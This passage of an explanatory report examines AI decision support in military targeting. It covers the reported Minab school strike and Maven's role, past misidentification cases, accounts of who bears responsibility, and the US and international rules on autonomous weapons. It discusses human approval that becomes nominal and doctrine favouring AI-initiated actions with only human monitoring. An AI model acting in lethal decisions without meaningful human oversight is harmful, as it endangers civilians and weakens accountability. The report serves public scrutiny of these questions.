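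The software's role is less certain. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, used Maven to plan its strikes. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's Claude model, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. This does not establish that either program selected the school, and The New Indian Express notes that the reporting does not show an AI system deciding to attack it. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports a more specific allegation, that Central Command's staff relied on Maven and apparently expected it to catch stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

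By another account, the software did flag the problem. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) says three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings from the Pentagon's target-development platform to re-verify old intelligence. Both accounts could be true if the platform flagged the age of the file and Maven did not detect that the building had changed. It would help to know how many of the other targets carried the same warning. If most did, staff may have stopped noticing it, as people do with alarms that are usually false.

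The New York Times reported that officers at Central Command used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency to create the coordinates, and that investigators did not yet know why nobody had double-checked the data. Speed is a poor excuse for that failure, because staff could have checked a fixed site long before the war.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people for the strike. It notes that public information showed a school at the site, but reviewers who had only the outdated file and did not compare images would have had little reason for doubt. The disagreement over whether humans or AI caused the strike is partly about wording. If staff stopped looking for stale data because they expected Maven to find it, they made an omission error, a human mistake that depends on the presence of a machine.

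The full inquiry remains unpublished. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, Bloomberg found that Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been all but complete for months, while the Pentagon said in October that the investigation was continuing. 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), citing an article in The Atlantic, reports that there was still no official explanation of the causes as of 22 November. The evidence that an American missile hit the school because of outdated data is strong, though Washington has not officially confirmed it. The evidence for AI's role comes from anonymous descriptions of the unpublished findings, and several of the published accounts repeat Bloomberg's,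 so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

The death toll also varies between sources. According to the Associated Press (2026), doctors at the local hospital estimated at least 108 bodies on the first day, which they thought was an undercount, and state media soon reported 168 dead. Iranian officials later said at least 175 people had died. The most detailed count, reported by DeCamp (2026) in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, comes from Minab's prosecutor, who in April put the final toll at 156: 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, while a November summary by 72news.ru still gave more than 170. No independent investigation has published a list that reconciles these figures.

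Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software could compare thousands of target records with recent images and catch changes such as a school behind a new wall. But the images must be newer than the records, and staff who rely on the software to find every outdated file would repeat the mistake that investigators reportedly found at Minab.

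### Which part failed

| Case | Sensors and records | Software | People | Organisation and design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Radar data correct; one misleading IFF reply | Tracked the plane correctly; could not identify its type | Announced an F-14 and reported a climb as a descent | Displays did not make the climb obvious; unknown contacts counted as hostile |
| Patriot, 2003 | No valid IFF reply from the Tornado | Classified allied aircraft as threats | Let the system fire or confirmed its label | Automatic mode by default; rote training; unsuitable displays |
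| Kabul, 2021 | Video worked | No part in the identification | Read ordinary errands as preparation for an attack | Poor communication; no team assigned to object |
| Minab, 2026 (reported) | Target record years out of date | Maven did not catch the error; another platform may have warned of old data | Did not re-verify the site | The 2019 note sat in an unconnected system |

The software itself clearly misidentified the target only in the Patriot case. But in all four cases, several people or systems relied on the same mistaken premise. Four members of the Vincennes crew reported or accepted that the aircraft was descending, the Patriot operators accepted the machine's label, and everyone who saw the Minab file worked from the same old entry. Each error could have been exposed by information from another source, such as the judgment aboard the Sides, a link to other air defence units, Ahmadi's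 employer or a recent photograph of the school.

### What accident reports leave out

These cases are famous because they ended in disaster, so they don't show how often such systems fail. Suppose one air defence system wrongly attacks a friendly aircraft once in 50 engagements and another does so once in 5,000. If each has had one notorious accident, a reader of the two inquiries would think the systems equally dangerous. CSET notes that both Patriot and Aegis have served successfully for decades, but calculating their error rates would require the numbers of contacts they identified correctly and incorrectly, which the armed services seldom publish.

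An inquiry also finds mistakes because it looks for them. Crowe made this point in the Vincennes endorsement, writing that no combat operation is flawless, even a successful one. If crews misread an altitude in 20 of every 100 engagements that end well, a misread altitude in one that ends badly may have had little to do with the result. To find out, investigators would have to examine ordinary engagements as closely as disasters, and armed forces have little incentive to fund such reviews.

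All four cases are attacks on the wrong target, so anyone who learned only from them would conclude that crews should wait longer before firing. The Navy had drawn the opposite lesson a year before the Vincennes incident, after an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate Stark with missiles in May 1987 and killed 37 sailors. According to Crowe, commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules emphasising that they did not have to be shot at before they responded. Rogers was following those rules when he fired. Correcting for one kind of error can make the other more likely, and this trade-off will not appear in a study that covers only one kind.

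Near misses would be more informative because there are more of them and they show what stopped the error, but the public rarely learns of them. An operator who rejects a false label leaves at most a log entry, and the correct judgment aboard the Sides is known only because another ship fired.

The first official account is often wrong as well. Crowe's description of Flight 655 stood until Fogarty's report came out that August. The military said the Kabul strike had disrupted an imminent attack, then admitted its mistake less than three weeks later, after journalists had traced Ahmadi's movements that day. In both cases outsiders could find the wreckage and name the dead. A mistaken strike in a remote place, or one whose victims nobody can identify, may never prompt an inquiry, and officials may count it as a success in their statistics.

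## Who answers for the result, and what the rules require

A thorough inquiry may still end without anyone being held responsible for the mistake. The Pentagon cleared the crew of the Vincennes, and in December 2021 it announced that it would punish no one for the strike in Kabul. In both cases people had misidentified the target themselves. When software is involved, more people share in the decision, including developers who wrote code years earlier and officers who set a threshold but never saw the target.

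Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer distinguish four kinds of responsibility in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a job, such as checking each clip before sounding the siren. Causal responsibility is the difference a person's actions made to the outcome. Legal responsibility exposes a person or organisation to punishment or a claim for compensation, and moral responsibility makes blame or praise appropriate. An operator who is ordered to check every target but sees only the machine's label has role responsibility but almost no causal responsibility. Douer and Meyer point out that the law may still treat this operator as fully liable.

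### From the operator to the state

Each design gives the people involved different things to answer for.

| | Approval design | Veto design | No chance to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Each approval, and the checks that should come before it | Failing to stop a wrong action, given enough time and information | Switching the system on and off as ordered |
| Commander | Target rules, staffing and the pace of approvals | The same, plus the choice to treat silence as consent | Where, when and against what the system may act |
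| Developer | Labels, scores and what the screen shows | The same, plus the countdown and the stop control | How the machine behaves within the commander's limits |
| State | Acts of its armed forces | Acts of its armed forces | Acts of its armed forces |

As the operator does less, more depends on the commander and the developer. If a vehicle's active protection system injures a bystander while intercepting a rocket, the crew had no time to prevent it, but the officer who ordered the system switched on in a crowded street had time to consider the risk.

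Courts rarely hold developers responsible. Relatives of the passengers on Flight 655 sued the American government and the companies that had built Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims because American law bars such suits over the military's combat activities. A developer can also deny responsibility for the data its software uses, as Palantir did after the Minab strike.

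State responsibility is the simplest kind, because a state answers for what its armed forces do, whether a person or a machine selected the target. In 1996 the United States agreed, without admitting liability, to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian passengers killed on Flight 655. Such payments compensate families but give the people who run a targeting system little reason to change it, since the money does not come from them.

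### The responsibility gap

The central problem is that there may be no one responsible for some of the harm a learning machine causes. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), arguing that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can foresee and control it. If a machine changes its own rules as it learns, its makers and operators may be unable to do either.

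Most military detectors fit this description only partly, because developers fix their settings when training ends. But no one wrote the rule the network uses to distinguish tanks from barns, and no one can list in advance the images on which it will fail. The language-model agents that Davidovic describes fit Matthias's argument better, since they choose their own search targets and store earlier results.

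In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow considered and rejected three candidates for blame when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. The programmers may have warned the military that the weapon would sometimes choose the wrong targets. The commander ordered its use but did not choose the victims. The machine chose them, but nobody can meaningfully punish it. Because Sparrow held that war can be just only if somebody can be responsible for each death, he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

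Military lawyers often cite command responsibility in reply. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a commander is liable for crimes by forces under his control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits machines poorly because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a missile battery cannot commit one.

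A better version of the reply is that commanders can answer for the risks they accept. Suppose tests show that a weapon attacks the wrong object once in 100 engagements, and a commander authorises 500. The commander should expect about five wrong attacks and can answer for accepting that number, even though nobody can tell which attacks they will be. Sparrow's objection then loses much of its force, because armies already hold officers to account for risks they knowingly took with artillery. The reply fails if the error rate found in testing no longer applies, for instance because it has snowed or the enemy has built decoys. In that case, the people who tested the weapon and approved it for use bear more responsibility, provided that someone can trace the failure to them.

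Criminal law leaves a gap in ordinary warfare too. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian for a fighter is seldom convicted. Autonomy makes this gap harder to close in one respect, because when an unsupervised machine makes the mistake, investigators have no human judgment about that target to examine. With a soldier, they can ask whether he or she was reckless.

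### The person who absorbs the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that an operator with little control can wrongly take the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Much of the early blame fell on the operators.

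A system that requires human approval creates this risk because there is always someone who approved the decision. After a wrongful death, it would be easy to identify the officer who reportedly had 20 seconds for each name on the Lavender list, and much harder to identify the commander who loosened the definition of a target. Semafor's sources may be right that people caused the strike on the school in Minab, but that would be true whether the reviewer was careless or had only an outdated file to work from.

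Military cases only partly support Elish. The crew of the Vincennes misread good data, and their superiors defended them. Armed forces have reasons to protect operators, who might otherwise hesitate in the next battle, so a failure can also end with no one taking the blame.

### Measuring a person's share

Douer and Meyer propose a way to calculate how much an operator contributes. If *Z* is whether the system acts and *Y* is everything the machine has concluded, the operator's causal share is

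share = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For an action with probability *p*, it equals −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*), which is 1 when *p* is 0.5 and 0 when the outcome is certain. The numerator is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the machine's part is known. That uncertainty must come from the operator, because the model assumes no other source of noise.

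Suppose a machine labels half of all contacts hostile. If an officer always follows the label, knowing the label leaves no uncertainty about the outcome, so the officer's share is 0%. If the officer's decisions are unrelated to the label, the share is 100%. If the officer reverses one label in ten at random, about 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the share is about 47%.

The same formula applies to the sensor network that picks up 10,000 events a day, including ten attacks, and raises about 109 alarms. The table assumes an approval design in which the operator sees only the alarms.

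| Operator | Alarms acted on per day | Causal share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms every alarm | 109 | 0% |
| Leans on the machine (confirms 99% of true and 80% of false alarms) | 89 | 10% |
| Judges independently (confirms 90% of true and 10% of false alarms) | 19 | 37% |
| Leaves one alarm in five unanswered and confirms the rest | 88 | 11% |

Even the independent operator, who rejects most alarms, has a causal share well below half, because the software decides about 9,890 of the 10,000 events before the operator sees anything. This supports Douer and Meyer's main conclusion that a person's causal share is often low even when the person has a major function, and that a promise to keep a human in the loop can therefore mislead.

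The last row of the table shows a weakness in the measure. The operator in that row never judges an alarm and only fails to answer some, yet has a slightly larger share than an operator who uses some judgment. In a veto design, the same neglect would give a share of 0, because the system would act on every alarm. The formula counts any human unpredictability as a contribution, so an operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would have a share of 1.

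A careful officer can also have a share of 0. If the machine is always right, an officer who examines each contact and always agrees gets the same share as one who never looks at the screen. If the machine then made its first mistake, the two officers' blame would differ greatly.

An older measure that Douer and Meyer discuss gives a different answer for the operator who always confirms. It applies to one past event and uses *N*, the smallest number of other changes that would have made a person's choice decisive. The person's responsibility is 1/(*N* + 1). If four officers must all approve a strike and all do, each could have stopped it alone, so *N* is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If three officers vote and a majority is enough, a unanimous vote gives each a responsibility of 1/2, because one other vote would have to change for theirs to be decisive.

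Douer and Meyer consider the older measure unsuitable for designing systems because it applies to known actions after the event, while a designer needs an average over future ones. A court, however, judges one past event. An operator who confirmed every target may have made no difference on average, but a refusal would have stopped the strike that killed the wrong person. Whether the operator is to blame then depends on whether they had a duty to check and enough time and evidence to do so, none of which entropy measures.

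The figures also depend on strong assumptions. The model assumes that the system's statistics stay the same over time and that operators know how accurate their machine is, and it leaves out time pressure. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), a follow-up demonstration of the model, describes itself as a proof of concept and an initial step. A military could still use the measure as a warning. If the logs of a system with human approval show a human share near zero, the military should find out whether the machine is accurate enough to explain it or the operators have stopped checking.

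### What a record must hold

Investigators need records both to assign blame for one strike and to estimate causal shares over many. For each detection that led to an action, they need at least the following.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Sensor data from before and after the detection | Whether the evidence supported the label |
| Model version and settings | Whether the error can be reproduced, and which other units use the same model |
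| Score and threshold, with the name of whoever set the threshold | Whether a stricter setting would have prevented the action |
| What the screen displayed | Whether the operator could have noticed the problem |
| Time spent on the review | Whether a real check was possible |
| The operator's decision and reasons | What the operator believed, and on what evidence |

Aegis had recorded Flight 655's track, so Rear Admiral Fogarty could establish that the aircraft was climbing. Without that recording, he would have had to rely on four crew members who remembered a descent. Operators should also enter their reasons when they decide, because they may misremember them later. Pilots in the experiment by Mosier and colleagues "remembered" cues that had never appeared.

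Counting misses also requires someone to keep and examine sensor data in which the software found nothing. A single camera recording at five megabits per second fills about 54 gigabytes a day, so a large network might keep everything for a few days and only a random sample for longer. The record should also include rejected recommendations.

The US military has had trouble establishing whether AI was involved in a strike. According to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, an American airstrike killed a student named Abdul-Rahman, and officials accepted that his death was a mistake and sent a letter of condolence. When reporters from the newspaper and Airwars asked Central Command whether AI had helped select the target, it first said there was no indication of this. It later said it had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of 85 that Schuyler Moore, then its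 chief technology officer, had described as using AI.

Airwars has also reviewed hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and found no investigation of the technology used to select the target in any of them. Classified logs may contain more information than a spokesperson can share. But if Central Command really can't identify which strikes used AI, it also can't compare how often strikes with and without AI hit the wrong target.

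The Pentagon does require some of this information in software development. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, since September 2026, teams that use AI to write or test software must record the models, their versions and any significant datasets. The rule doesn't apply to targeting, but it weakens the argument that keeping such records is impractical.

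Outside scrutiny of the Pentagon has increased. In May 2026, its inspector general reviewed the department's work on civilian harm. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Meanwhile, the administration has tried to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which develops training and doctrine to reduce civilian casualties. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) notes that Congress required the Pentagon to create the center, so only Congress can remove the requirement.

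### Which rules reach decision support

Most rules written for military autonomy apply to weapons, and a program that recommends targets may not count as one.

| Rule | Weapon that selects its own targets | Software that advises a person |
|---|---|---|
| International humanitarian law | Applies to its use | Applies to any attack that follows |
| Legal review of new weapons | Applies | Depends on whether lawyers treat the software as part of a weapon |
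| US Directive 3000.09 | Applies, with senior review for some systems | Reaches targeting functions inside a weapon, but not separate planning software |
| US targeting doctrine of April 2026 | Applies as guidance | Applies as guidance |
| House defence bill, as of June 2026 | Would revise the existing directive | Would extend the directive to mission planning |
| Instrument under discussion in Geneva | Is its subject | Falls outside, as long as a person makes the decision |

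International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, has the widest reach. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). These duties apply whether an informant or an algorithm identified the target. They do not specify how much checking counts as a feasible precaution when software proposes 1,000 targets in a day.

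American law does not fill that gap. Lyngaas (2026) writes in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the law makes commanders responsible for decisions to kill but sets no explicit limits on where in the targeting process they may use AI. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions". That could be true whether officers examine every target closely or confirm every recommendation.

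According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, American doctrine includes an optional process called target vetting, which tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. It is unclear whether Central Command used it before the attack on Iran.

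Legal reviews of weapons can also miss software that affects an attack. In September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the delivery of counter-drone defences. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information, while equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, will not face extensive review. This is reasonable for a microphone that only sounds a siren, but if the microphone's classifier is used to aim a gun, its false alarms matter as much as the gun's accuracy. The memorandum also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, which is fair as long as they consider both risks.

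### The American directive and the new doctrine

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander who limits a weapon to a certain area, time and type of target may exercise enough judgment to comply.

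The directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. Several kinds are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or a base against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided the systems fire at objects such as missiles. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, so it applies to software that finds or ranks targets when that software is inside a weapon. It does not cover Maven, which is a separate planning platform.

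To close this gap, the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called a "big change", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The extension would require new tests, because reviewers would have to examine how officers use a recommendation as well as how a weapon behaves.

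In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. That deadline passed in September, and no revised text had appeared in public reporting by early December. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's definitions need an update and that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

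The clearest sign of the Pentagon's direction is its targeting doctrine, which it revised in April 2026 without announcing the change. Bloomberg reviewed the unpublished document, and The Straits Times carried its account. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The person would then veto actions rather than approve them, or would only watch if there were no time to intervene. The chapter adds that the speed of future war and adversaries' advances may require "completely autonomous systems".

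The document also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and says AI-enhanced decisions need "unambiguous ethical guidelines", which it does not supply. An appendix states that automation does not replace human thinking, and the doctrine leaves commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use. Doctrine guides officers but does not authorise a weapon, and a chapter about the future carries even less authority, so the directive still governs what the services may deploy. But The Straits Times calls the document the most explicit sign yet that the Pentagon is focused on removing people from life-and-death decisions.

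On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is due to begin operating by October 2027 and that Congress must authorise its creation. A single command could make it clearer who answers for a drone's software. The command's approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, concerns speed, scale and cost, and does not mention civilian harm.

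Developers have tried to set limits by contract. Contracts can cover decision support more easily than rules about weapons can. Anthropic sought safeguards in its contract with the Pentagon, arguing that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon rejected these safeguards. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), it then designated the company a supply chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI. A military with several suppliers can usually replace one that insists on limits, so contracts are a weak substitute for law. They also let an unelected company decide what an army may do.

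### Britain's debate

British policy long held that weapons would always be under human control and that no offensive system would attack a target without a person's involvement. In its 2023 report *Proceed with Caution*, a House of Lords committee urged the government to define autonomous weapons and to ensure human control at every stage of their life. Defence officials have since considered relaxing the policy.

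*Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), published by the charity Action on Armed Violence, criticises Britain's plans over human control, civilian casualties and the Ministry of Defence's failure to record civilian harm. Without records of the civilians it harms now, the ministry cannot later show whether autonomous targeting harmed fewer.

### The Geneva talks

International negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a few countries can block a proposal that most support. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for blocking talks in December 2021 on a binding treaty, which a majority of countries at the conference supported.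 The United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead, but it received little support.

The members met again in November 2026. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a treaty, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

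The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Over the next two years, the experts are to draft an instrument and recommend its legal force. A News quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, as saying that the path to a binding instrument is "still open". The mandate does not restrict any weapon in the meantime.

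The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the result a missed opportunity. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and restricts the rest. Under this proposal, a naval gun that fires at incoming missiles could remain in service with limits on its use, while a drone that searched for soldiers by itself would be illegal. The ICRC also pointed to an October vote at the UN General Assembly in which 163 states called for negotiations. The Assembly decides by majority, so that vote could show wide support but not override the consensus rule in Geneva.

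Besides wanting freedom of action, the countries that build such weapons have other reasons to resist a treaty. A state that gave them up could not easily verify that a rival had done the same, because a software update can turn a system that requires human approval into an automatic one without changing the hardware. Existing humanitarian law also forbids attacks on civilians by any means. Supporters of a treaty answer that the existing rules are too general for commanders to know in advance what they must check. The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex assessments those rules require, and warns that weapons that target people could spread to armed groups and criminals.

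States that want a ban could also leave the consensus process. Human Rights Watch notes that the treaties against antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions came about through separate negotiations. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, and a ban without them would not bind the militaries most able to build autonomous weapons.

### Machines that may err less than soldiers

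Some opponents of a ban argue that it could lead to more civilian deaths. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a machine, which feels no fear or anger and need not protect itself, could hold its fire in situations where a soldier would shoot. In a related argument for decision support, some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more AI could catch old mistakes, for instance by checking a target against public maps and flagging any conflict for a person to review.

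If soldiers attacked the wrong target in 20 of 1,000 attacks and a machine did so in 10, using the machine would prevent ten mistaken attacks. Anyone who prefers the soldiers would have to explain why having a person to blame justifies the additional victims. Sparrow's argument implies that it can, since he regards accountability as a condition of fighting justly. Others would accept the machine if the state and its commanders took responsibility for its mistakes in advance.

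The lower error rate has to hold in war, though. Suppose a fifth of the attacks take place in snow, where the machine's error rate rises to 10% and the soldiers' stays the same. The machine then makes 28 wrong attacks, while the soldiers make 20. Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so one unexpected condition can produce the same mistake across a whole front before anyone corrects it.

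Identifying targets accurately is also only part of the decision. A machine may correctly identify a rocket launcher beside a block of flats, but somebody still has to judge whether destroying it justifies the likely deaths. Experts told Lyngaas that the technology is not ready to make that judgment and that militaries should never delegate it to a machine. Arkin's argument is therefore most persuasive where few civilians are present, as with missiles over open sea, and least persuasive in cities, where civilians most need better protection.

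### What the public accepts

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries in January 2026. It asked about decision support, systems with a human in the loop and fully autonomous systems, each in a lethal and a non-lethal version. Public support fell as automation increased and was lower for lethal uses. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country.

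People who thought AI was beneficial were the most supportive of its military use, and those with hawkish foreign policy views were also more supportive. The belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions was linked mainly to attitudes toward fully autonomous lethal force. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of military uses overall, perhaps because they thought their country would need such systems to counter other countries that had them.

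A survey question about decision support describes a person who decides, without specifying whether that person has five seconds or an hour, or can see the evidence. Respondents may therefore have accepted something quite different from a review at the pace reported in recent wars.
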